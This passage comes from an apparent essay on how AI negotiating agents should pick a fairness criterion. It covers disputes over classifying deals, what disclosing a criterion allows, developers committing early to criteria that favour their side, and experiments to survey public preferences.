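This is a persuasive reason not to let one body fix one criterion for everything. But using different criteria for different categories of deal creates disputes about which category a deal belongs to. A hospital buying scanners might call the purchase healthcare and ask that patients' needs take priority, while the manufacturer calls it commerce. If each agent classified the deal for itself, they could follow the same rulebook and still apply different criteria. A marketplace could avoid this by assigning the category before bargaining starts, but it would then hold much of the power to choose the criterion.

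### What disclosure would allow

If an agent disclosed its criterion before a negotiation, its counterpart could adopt the same one, immediately propose a suitable outcome, ask for a mediator or decline to deal. In the running example, if one agent maximised the sum and the other was egalitarian, they could agree to toss a coin instead of losing everything, provided they learned of the difference in time.

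Besides the name of the agent's criterion, the counterpart would need to know the starting point from which the agent measures gains, how it compares payoffs and how it breaks ties. The counterpart would also need evidence that the agent behaves as described, which an outside tester could provide by trying the agent on a list of deals for which the criteria give different results.

Developers can also use disclosure as a bargaining tactic. As with insistent agents, the side that commits first leaves the other side to give way, so each developer has a reason to commit early to whichever criterion favours its own side. A counterpart that knows the criterion can also work out which false reports would benefit it.

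A partial remedy is to require each developer to publish one criterion for all its agents in a given kind of deal, whichever side they represent. A company whose agents both buy and sell could then not maximise the sum when that favours the buyer and switch to maximising the minimum when it doesn't. The requirement would do little to restrain a company whose agents always take the same side.

### What would settle the matter

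Experiments could address some of the disagreement. Researchers could ask people in several countries to rank the sum, the minimum, the product and an average with a specified floor, without knowing which party they would be. They should use more than one wording, and ask separately about agents that bargain for a client and agents that allocate public resources. They could then count the same ballots under several voting methods. If one criterion won under all of them, the choice of method would not matter in practice. If the winner changed, as it did with the 23 voters, people would need to agree on how to count before holding a public vote.

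The researchers could next tell participants their roles and let them instruct their agents to depart from the winning criterion. If most participants kept to it even when it left them worse off, developers could adopt it as a default with little enforcement. If most departed from it, a regulator or marketplace would have to enforce a common criterion, or principals would in effect choose their own. Large differences between uses would support separate standards.

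No experiment can show whether a minority ought to accept a criterion it voted against. If the parties can refuse a deal without serious loss, each can decide for itself whether to accept the criterion. When refusing would mean serious loss, as with public housing or medical care, someone the affected people can hold to account should choose the criterion. That rules out the AI agents, and a private developer has a weak claim to the role.
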